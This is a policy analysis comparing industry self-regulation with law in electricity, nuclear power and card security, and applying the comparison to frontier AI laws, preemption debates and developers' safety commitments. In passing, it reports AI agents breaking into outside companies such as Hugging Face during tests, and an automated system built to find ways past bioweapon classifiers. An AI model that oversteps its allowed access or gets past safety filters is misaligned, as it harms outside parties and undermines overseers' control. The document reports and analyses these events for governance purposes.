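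On August 14, 2003, high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that a utility, FirstEnergy, had failed to trim. A software fault had disabled the alarms in its control room, and its operators did not see the danger in time. The failure spread across eight states and Ontario and left about 50 million people without power. An American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy and others had violated the industry's voluntary standards, and its first recommendation was to make them mandatory, with penalties.

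Congress made the electricity industry's reliability standards mandatory through the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The industry body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), still writes the standards, but they need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC can send a standard back or order NERC to write a new one, but it cannot write one itself. The rules became enforceable in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout the year before.

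FERC's power to order a standard has produced quick results. In April 2013, gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. Eleven months later, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a physical security standard, and NERC met the deadline. The card networks, which had no agency setting them a deadline, took almost seven years to require protection against the kind of attack that struck British Airways.

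The arrangement works less well where the industry has kept a practice voluntary. After a cold spell in February 2011 caused blackouts in Texas, staff of FERC and NERC recommended that companies protect power plants from freezing. Over the next ten years, NERC issued guidance but no binding rule, and FERC did not use its power to order one. In February 2021 another storm froze many plants, along with the wells and pipelines that supplied them with gas, and more than 4.5 million homes lost power. Texas officials counted 246 deaths. Binding rules on cold weather took effect in 2023.

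Large blackouts are too rare to show whether the 2005 law reduced them. The change in enforcement is much easier to see, since companies now pay fines for violations that once carried no fine. But some details of enforcement are still kept from the public. When NERC announced a $10 million penalty for 127 cybersecurity violations in 2019, it withheld the company's name, and journalists identified it as Duke Energy. Google's plan for confidential audit reports would also limit what the public can learn.

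### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

The best example of enforcement by peers is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it threatened every company that owned a reactor. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and regulators against the whole industry.

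Every American company that operates a commercial reactor belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff from other companies, to watch people work for about two weeks. INPO then scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the scores from the public but shows them to the chief executives at a yearly meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

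Embarrassment is the mildest sanction. The companies insure their plants through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, which requires INPO membership and considers the scores when setting premiums. Congress also gave each company a financial stake in the safety of the others' plants. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, every operator has to contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million for each of its reactors.

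Companies that ignore the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) know that it can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. King and Lenox report that INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because its operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that management was at fault, and the chief executive soon left.

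American reactors produced 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000, and unplanned shutdowns became far less common. INPO was only partly responsible, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Both have missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's visiting teams nor the NRC's inspectors had stopped it.

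Frontier AI shares some of these conditions. There are even fewer leading developers than nuclear operators, and they could evaluate each other's work. A catastrophe at one company could bring harsh laws for all. But most utilities had local monopolies and could pass the cost of safety on to their customers, so they lost nothing by teaching another plant their best methods. AI developers compete for the same customers, and an engineer visiting a rival would see its most valuable secrets. They also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act or the NRC. Of the three things that gave INPO its strength, AI developers have only the shared reputation, which the chemical companies also had.

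### What RAND found in seven security programs

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the policy research organization RAND, compared seven American programs that make companies meet security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It also drew on interviews with officials, AI company staff and cybersecurity experts. Programs needed an organization with enough authority, money and expertise; clear requirements; a way to verify compliance; and penalties or lost privileges for companies that fell short. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more security gaps remained.

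For AI, they describe three possible programs and a looser fourth option, and rate each:

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood that companies comply | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law with government inspections, penetration tests and power to suspend operations | High | High | High |
| Security approval as a condition of selling AI to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
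| Certification by an industry consortium | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation, with help from government | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are informed judgments about programs that do not exist yet, so they carry less weight than measured results. The reasoning behind the third row is still persuasive. A consortium has a reason to keep its rules mild, because strict ones will drive away the members it most needs. However, developers may take rules more seriously if they helped write them, and those rules are more likely to suit how the companies work.

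Mitch and colleagues advise policymakers to choose an approach based on how dangerous they think frontier AI is. They say the prospect of catastrophic harm may justify a government-led program with strict standards. They expect companies to withstand attacks by foreign states only under that approach, and stealing model weights is an obvious aim for such an attack.

Even the proposed consortium is stricter than the September accord. It would list certified companies in a public registry, decertify those that fell short and announce the reasons. The accord also requires an outside auditor, but it has no registry and issues no certificate that a company could lose. A government program could be neglected too, as when Congress let the law authorizing the Department of Homeland Security's security program for chemical plants expire in July 2023.

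### Who would pay for an AI security failure?

Members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) enforce its rules partly because accidents cost them money, whereas much of the loss from a frontier AI failure would fall on third parties. If a foreign state stole a model's weights, the developer would lose some of its lead over competitors, but victims of later cyberattacks who sued would have to prove that the stolen model made the attacks possible. Even if they won, the damages might not cover their losses.

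Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer worth $50 billion faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. Lawyers would call this developer judgment-proof because it could not pay for all the damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is at most $50 million, because it cannot lose more than its $50 billion. If it weighed only its own money, it would refuse a precaution that cost $100 million a year and removed the risk completely.

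Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that compulsory insurance could close part of this gap. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can inspect a company, charge more for bad practice, pay for safety research or refuse cover. But insurance also gives the company less reason to be careful, since someone else pays. The public gains only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect. Trout thinks this is most likely with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers punish a company for a faulty product but not for harm to strangers.

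He would have the law require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialized mutual like the one nuclear operators share. Developers could not meet the requirement with an insurer that they alone owned. In the mutual, each developer would have a financial reason to object to another's carelessness, an incentive that INPO's system includes and a voluntary pledge lacks. Competitors might therefore agree to tighten rules to keep their own premiums down.

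Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance. Critics can cite insurers in other fields that have cut prices below the real risk to win business, accepted paperwork as proof of safety, and helped clients hide information that could be used against them. Pricing frontier AI risk would be especially hard because no frontier AI catastrophe has happened. Fathom's objection that insurers cannot price a risk until the law establishes who is liable also applies. A mutual would have less incentive to undercut rivals, but it would still need engineers who could judge a developer's defenses.

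On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its models' break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The harm was small compared with a catastrophe, and OpenAI could afford to pay for it, so the main question is whether a developer is liable for what its model does to an outside company during a test that no customer requested.

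The outcome could also change how AI companies write their own standards. In a negligence case, following common industry practice is evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports. Few tugs carried them, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry might have lagged behind. If courts treat AI developers the same way, following a weak industry standard will not protect them, and they will have a reason to write a strong one. If courts or legislators instead treat compliance as a complete defense, each company will save money by keeping the standard easy to meet. The case is only weeks old, and a settlement would leave the question open.

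## Do industry standards hold off legislation or turn into it?

Industry standards have sometimes stopped legislation, but they have more often shaped it. Three states wrote parts of the card networks' security standard, PCI DSS, into law. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union built their frontier AI rules around the kind of safety framework that companies were already publishing.

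The clearest case of a standard stopping a law comes from California in 2007. After thieves took tens of millions of card numbers from the retailer TJX, the legislature passed a bill that would have limited the card data shops could keep and made breached shops pay to replace cards. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger vetoed it, writing that the card industry already had minimum security standards and that a state law might conflict with them.

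### The 2009 hearing on card security

On March 31, 2009, two months after Heartland disclosed its breach, a House Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on whether PCI DSS reduced cybercrime. Rita Glavin testified for the Justice Department, Robert Russo for the PCI Security Standards Council and Joseph Majka for Visa. Michael Jones of Michaels and David Hogan of the National Retail Federation spoke for the retailers.

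Yvette Clarke, who chaired the subcommittee, opened with the results of an investigation by the full House Committee on Homeland Security. The committee reported that the largest merchants spent as much as $18 million a year on compliance, yet it found the standard to be "of questionable strength and effectiveness." The networks could update the standard only by unanimous consent. Clarke wanted it to require more penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems.

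Bennie Thompson, chairman of the full committee, accused the card companies of caring less about security than about shifting their fraud costs to others. He feared that as long as they wrote the standards, "we will never see a more secure system." He said Congress had to seriously consider whether it could keep relying on rules that an industry wrote and enforced for itself. CU Times, a trade paper for credit unions, saw "a looming threat of legislation" in the lawmakers' concerns.

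Hogan gave an example of what Thompson meant. In 2007 the federation had proposed letting shops stop storing full card numbers, a remedy like the one Jones wanted, but the proposal never moved forward. Russo reasonably told the subcommittee that compulsory encryption would cost more than many small merchants could afford. The federation's proposal would have spared them that expense, because they would have had no stored card numbers to encrypt.

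Thompson said the current system was not working, but other speakers at the hearing weakened the threat. Daniel Lungren, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, praised the industry for its work on the standard and did not want government to interfere with private ingenuity. Glavin, speaking for the Justice Department, warned that hackers would find ways past even full compliance but still urged every company that handles card data to follow PCI DSS.

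Thompson's committee also had little power to carry out the threat, because bills on commercial data security went mainly to other committees. One of those bills passed the House in December 2009. It would have required the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write security rules for companies that hold personal data, and required those companies to notify people after a breach. The Senate never voted on it, but the House clearly did not think PCI DSS had made a law unnecessary.

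### The hearings after Target

The Target breach of late 2013 led to several more hearings in early 2014. Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, apologized to the Senate Judiciary Committee and promised to speed up a $100 million plan to bring chip cards to the company's stores. Edith Ramirez, who chaired the FTC, asked for the power to fine companies with poor data security, because the FTC usually cannot seek fines for a first offense.

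The Council's witnesses argued against new regulation, telling Congress that a government standard would be less effective than PCI DSS and slower to adapt to new threats. The Council's delay in protecting online payment pages later weakened the argument about speed.

In 2015 two House committees approved competing bills. The Energy and Commerce Committee voted 29 to 20 in April for a bill requiring "reasonable" security, which the FTC and state attorneys general would have enforced. The Financial Services Committee heard in May from lobbyists for banks and retailers and from Stephen Orfei, by then the Council's general manager. In December it approved a bill that would have given retailers duties modeled on those of banks. Neither bill reached the House floor.

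### Why Congress never passed a data-security law

The competing bills grew out of a dispute between banks and retailers. Banks have had a legal duty to protect customers' data since the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999. They wanted retailers to have a similar duty, and to pay for the cards that banks had to replace after a retailer was breached. Retailers replied that rules written for banks did not suit shops, and that banks should have to tell customers about their own breaches. Each side found a sympathetic committee, but neither could get a bill through both chambers.

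State law was an equally serious obstacle. By 2015, 47 states had laws requiring companies to disclose breaches. Companies wanted a single federal law to replace them, but many Democrats refused to give up stronger state protections. In July 2015, 47 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders to oppose preempting state laws. Supporters of a federal law therefore could not satisfy both the companies and the states.

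PCI DSS probably mattered less than either dispute. It covered only card data, while most of the bills also covered information such as Social Security numbers. In 2017 thieves stole personal data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax, and most of those people did not have a card number taken. Congress made credit freezes free the next year but still did not pass a general data-security law. If PCI DSS had been the main obstacle, Congress should have found it easier to regulate data that the standard did not cover.

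### Three states that wrote the card standard into law

State legislatures were less divided. Each of these three laws uses PCI DSS differently:

| State | In force | What the law takes from PCI DSS | What a firm gains by complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | 2007, with liability from 2008 | The ban on keeping magnetic-stripe data, security codes and PIN data after a payment is approved | It does not owe banks their breach costs under this law |
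| Nevada | 2010 | The whole standard, in its current version | It owes no damages for a breach, unless through gross negligence or intentional misconduct |
| Washington | 2010 | The annual assessment, as a defense | It does not owe banks the cost of replacing cards |

Minnesota wrote into law the rule that was easiest to check. A court only has to decide whether the shop kept data it should have deleted, and no assessor has to judge the rest of its security. Nevada went furthest by requiring firms that accept cards to follow the entire standard. Because the law refers to the current version, each revision by the Council changes Nevada's requirements without a vote in the legislature. When the Council exempted some small online merchants from its script rules in 2025, the exemption applied in Nevada too.

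Nevada and Washington offer a safe harbor, a clause that protects a firm from liability if it meets certain conditions. Suppose thieves steal 2 million card numbers from a large retailer in Washington, and banks spend $5 to replace each card. The banks can recover the $10 million if they show that the retailer's failure to take reasonable care caused the breach. But the retailer owes them nothing under the statute if the stolen data was encrypted or if the retailer had passed a PCI DSS assessment within the previous year.

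Washington's law also treats that assessment as irrevocable, so the retailer keeps its protection even if an investigator later finds that the assessor missed something. The card networks, by contrast, treat a breached firm as noncompliant even if it holds a valid certificate. Washington's approach gives firms certainty, and so a good reason to pay for an assessment. But it would have protected Heartland, whose assessors had overlooked the same flaw for years. Nevada's safe harbor depends on whether a firm actually complied, so a mistaken certificate would not necessarily protect it.

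The FTC does not treat a certificate of compliance with an industry standard as a safe harbor. In 2015 it accused LifeLock, an identity-theft protection company, of violating an earlier order on data security. LifeLock had a PCI DSS certificate but settled for $100 million, according to Ropes & Gray's *FTC Launches Study of Assessment Process* (2016). Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, pointing out that the FTC had treated such certificates as important evidence in its settlement with the hotel company Wyndham. Three of her colleagues replied that "certifications alone will not suffice."

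### The retailers' complaint to the FTC

On May 23, 2016, the National Retail Federation asked the FTC to investigate the Council. The federation's general counsel, Mallory Duncan, argued that the card networks were using their market power to impose the standard on businesses that could not afford to refuse cards. Fortune's *NRF Wants FTC to Investigate Credit Card Giants Over Antitrust Worries* (2016), a Reuters story, reports that the federation called the Council an "anticompetitive barrier to innovation" in its letter because compliance used up money that retailers could have spent on other kinds of security.

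The federation also complained about who paid for the cards' weaknesses. "Rather than fixing the cards, the industry came up with PCI," its spokesman Craig Shearman said in EcommerceBytes' *Retailers Accuse Credit Card Council of Antitrust Practices*. In his view, the standard let banks and networks blame retailers for breaches that stronger cards would have made less damaging. The switch to chip cards supports his view for counterfeit fraud in shops but not for online fraud.

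The PCI Security Standards Council said it strongly disagreed with the federation's "unfounded assertions." It told EcommerceBytes that the federation was a participating organization from 2007 to 2011 and ran for a seat on the board of advisors in 2009, but lost a vote open to every participant. Duncan had also met the Council's general manager in April 2016 without raising any of the complaints. The Council had answered retailers similarly in 2009, writing that its process "offers all stakeholders a voice."

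That reply shows that retailers could take part, but their complaint was that the five networks had kept control. Duncan also argued that the Council met none of the federal government's principles for voluntary standards bodies, which include a balance of interests and a right of appeal. Russo had relied on the same federal policy in 2009, when he described the Council to Congress as one of hundreds of private standards bodies whose work Congress had told agencies to use. The retailers had the stronger argument, because a body that gives the final decision to five companies on one side of a market does not balance the interests of both sides.

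The FTC does not appear to have taken any public action on the complaint. The dispute suggests that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI will not satisfy smaller developers by giving them a vote on an advisory board if its founders keep the final say.

### How company frameworks became legal duties

Frontier AI legislation began with California's Senate Bill 1047, which went well beyond what companies were doing. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on computing providers and auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from the industry. He objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. Schwarzenegger had claimed that PCI DSS was sufficient, but Newsom did not claim the same of company frameworks.

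The laws that followed are much closer to company practice. Researchers at CSIS compared state bills with European and voluntary frameworks and found that the strictest proposals had failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law." Most of these laws require a published safety framework, risk assessments, measures to reduce the risks, and security for model weights. Anthropic had offered legislators a template for such a law while they were debating the bills.

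| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety framework | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, following steps in the Code |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Optional, but the developer must say whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Compulsory audit | Expected under the Code, with exceptions |
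| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

State attorneys general enforce the California and New York laws in court. Before 2026, a company that promised to run a biological-weapons test and released a model without running it would have faced mostly embarrassment. Under these laws it could be sued, even though nobody had required that particular test.

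But the company can still change the promise. The state laws let a developer lower its own standard as long as it publishes any material change to its framework within 30 days. A merchant in Nevada can't lower PCI DSS, because the Council writes it. The state laws also give companies a reason to be vague, since a promise of "appropriate testing" is harder to break than a promise to run a named test. A law could limit this by specifying in more detail what every framework must contain, but then legislators would be writing part of the standard.

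New York's RAISE Act shows how bills moved toward the companies' approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and cut the top fine to $3 million. She presented the result as a common benchmark with California. That suggests she was motivated more by consistency between the two states than by trust in the companies, although the companies had also lobbied hard against the earlier version.

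Illinois has gone further than company practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that SB 315 requires independent audits of large developers but does not create a system for licensing the auditors. Without licensing, a company can still choose a lenient auditor. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026, and by October Hashim was listing it with the California and New York laws.

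### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect their models and report serious incidents. These duties are broad, so a Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out how to meet them. Independent experts chosen by the European Commission drafted the Code after consulting companies, researchers and civil society groups. The industry wrote PCI DSS but not the Code, though each company that signs the Code must write its own safety framework.

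Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. Meta refused to sign in 2025, so it has to show compliance another way. A company that signs and follows the Code can use it as evidence of compliance, which gives it some of the benefit of a safe harbor. But the Commission can still find that the company broke the Act, so signing doesn't give it the certainty that Washington gives retailers.

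The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. According to The Next Web, it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose the fines in the table. For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $3 billion, or 3,000 times California's maximum for a single violation.

The first test may come soon. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after both disclosed break-ins over the summer. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

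The companies may have a defense, because the Act exempts some research and testing done before a product goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the summer's tests. If they are right, the Commission could punish a company for the model it sells but not for an accident during its development. California's law goes further on this point by requiring large developers to address catastrophic risks from their own internal use of a model.

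### Attempts to displace state AI laws

Companies that dislike state rules can also ask Congress to void them. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on any state law that would "limit," "restrict" or "regulate" AI models or automated decision systems, except laws that made AI easier to deploy. Senators tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years, but the compromise collapsed. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

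The moratorium would have suspended state safety rules without putting federal ones in their place, leaving frontier AI companies with their own frameworks and no government to enforce them. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that by November Republicans were looking for another way to pass preemption. They considered attaching it to the annual defense bill, but the version Congress passed in December did not include it.

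President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states whose laws the administration considered onerous, according to CSIS. Frontier AI laws are difficult for the task force to challenge because they don't conflict with any federal statute on frontier AI, since none exists. It has to rely on the Constitution or on older laws written for other purposes. The funding threat could be more effective against a state that depends on the money. In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state AI laws.

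The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, was much narrower. Its three-year preemption clause covered only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, and left states free to regulate how people use and sell AI. It would also have created federal duties similar to those in the state laws. Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," with state attorneys general still able to enforce the federal version. Roll Call noted that the bill itself did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

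The federal version would have required developers to hire a licensed auditor, which neither California nor New York does. But it would have given them 15 days to report most serious incidents, compared with 3 in New York. The draft also left it unclear whether some state laws would count as regulating development or use, which the courts would have had to decide. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, a state chatbot law might require a company to change how it trains or tests a model.

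House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation was already running ads in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts, urging her to oppose preemption. Its president, former congressman Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the floor that state laws provided into a federal ceiling. His objection would be weaker if the federal regulator could raise that ceiling quickly, but the draft mostly left that to Congress.

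The sponsors kept preemption when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Its supporters wanted uniform national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic's leaked October draft bill would have displaced the same three state laws. Hashim reported that it was also written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Neither the Commerce Department nor the states could have strengthened the draft's safety rules, so only Congress could have done so. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and would change.

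### Why the later bills dropped preemption

None of the three frontier AI bills in Congress by December would displace stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable." The summer's break-ins by AI agents are probably the main reason. Hashim wrote in October that AI safety mattered much less politically when Trahan and Obernolte were drafting their bill, and that stronger state laws were now on the way. A sponsor who tried to preempt the states would therefore have lost more support than in June.

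Trahan also had less reason to offer preemption, which companies and many Republicans want in return for accepting federal rules. Obernolte had been her partner but has not joined her revised bill, though she says they are still talking. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, so sponsors have less need to win Republican votes in the House. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, whose administration asked for preemption in March, can veto whatever passes. A sponsor who wants a law before 2029 may have to offer preemption again.

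## Have frontier AI developers kept their own commitments?

Frontier AI developers have mostly kept the commitments that were easy to keep. There is much less evidence about commitments that would delay a release or slow research, partly because a company can rewrite a rule before it applies. Most of the evidence also comes from the companies, so a company may appear to have kept its commitments only because it has published nothing bad about itself.

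### Scores on the 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question where they found enough evidence of a yes.

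The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60 percent. Membership may have made them more careful, but they are also large developers that publish a lot about their models, which the method rewards.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. On the three questions about this, the 16 companies together earned about eight of a possible 48 points, an average of 17 percent. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, earned none.

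A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. A company could protect its weights well without saying how, because a detailed account would help thieves and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Some of the eleven companies also had less to protect. Meta was giving away the weights of its main models, and Wang and colleagues thought the commitment was inappropriate for companies that mostly do not develop models.

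The scores can also be too generous. A company earned the same point for describing a thorough test as for describing a poor one, and some criteria, such as whether it "advances AI safety research," are easy to meet. The scores don't measure what the commitments changed. For example, OpenAI hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do such testing. Measuring the effect would require comparing signatories' conduct with that of similar companies that did not sign, or with their own conduct before signing.

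The study is most useful as evidence about how the White House designed the commitments. The White House assigned nobody to check them and did not ask companies to report back. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to meet each part of it. The September 2026 accord does not require this.

### Ratings of the published safety frameworks

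Companies can easily keep commitments that are vague enough. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent.

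They also calculated a "peer ceiling," the score a company would get if it copied the best practice that any of the 12 had already adopted on each criterion:

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance (who decides, and who checks the decision) | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation (thresholds and how to measure them) | 17% | 39% |
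| Whole framework | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling is a fairer benchmark than 100 percent, because aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their practices. The largest gap is in governance, which companies could improve without new science. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive in charge of risk.

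Most companies scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks. All scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept, because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure severity. They had few concrete protections against losing control of a model and mostly described open research questions instead.

Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing expensive steps, such as pausing development. California can fine a developer for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A prosecutor would probably struggle to prove that a company had failed to consider such a step.

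The scores are based on companies' documents, and companies may do more or less than they promise. The scores also measure only whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. SaferAI's benchmark comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also helped write this study, so it partly measures how closely companies agree with SaferAI. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 revision, which would probably raise the company's score on governance and lower it on binding safeguards.

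Newer ratings are less detailed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates six ways of governing AI against standards from political theory, such as whether the people affected can challenge a decision. It describes frontier companies' voluntary commitments as having the weakest institutional design of the six. Rost made all the ratings alone and presents his findings as hypotheses for other raters to test.

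### Why Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the earliest frontier safety framework. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required any model that crossed a capability threshold to have the next level's safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied Level 3 to a new model as a precaution, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold. Level 3 includes classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers about chemical and biological weapons.

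On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced much of this system with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) said that Level 3 had been feasible at a reasonable cost, but gave three reasons why the old approach would not work at higher levels. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

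Anthropic's other reasons were that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to provide some safeguards on its own. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible."

Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now lists what it plans to do alone separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

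The point about state attackers is persuasive, since a promise no company can keep protects nobody. The argument about competitors is weaker. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen," so it gave up the promise before keeping it had begun to hurt the company. Thomas quotes the company as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," and concludes that competition had left it no choice. But Anthropic still had a choice in February, because it had met every level its policy then required.

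Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also objects that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Anthropic could correctly reply that it had always kept the right to revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. These facts are a good reason not to treat a policy that its owner can amend as a substitute for law.

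Anthropic did add some useful commitments. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, shows the unredacted version to at least 200 employees, and commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed its own procedures. It also publishes a safety roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of these goals in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system that found ways past its biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic chose this goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

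The risk reports have also revealed a serious lapse. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had been off for 11 months in a system that contractors used to give feedback on its models. The gap covered 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also lowered a verdict it had given in its February report. The report served its purpose, since a company that wanted only to look good would not have published this. But the lapse affected the safeguard that Anthropic had described as its policy's main success, and outsiders learned of it only because the company told them.

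### A threshold crossed on paper

The revised policy then had its first big test. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told securities regulators that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research.

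In the policy's example of doubling, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement (3 × 3). Doubling that pace would mean two years' worth of progress in one year, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

Anthropic's August risk report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the danger of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Anthropic had shown the private version of the report to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Zinner notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. With the example's numbers, that would multiply progress by about 76 in a year instead of 81. Most of the researchers involved at METR and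 Anthropic still leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

Five days after METR published, Anthropic said the threshold had been met, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Counting forecasts was the cautious choice, because measurements show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But Anthropic did not name the future models in its filing or say how much acceleration it expects, and Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website.

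Anthropic made this disclosure in a document that securities law requires. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, but nobody outside the company has a similar remedy for a misleading risk report unless a law provides one. Between October 26 and November 10, Anthropic first warned investors that it might not notice an acceleration in time, then admitted that it had missed one in the past, and then said that it had met the threshold.

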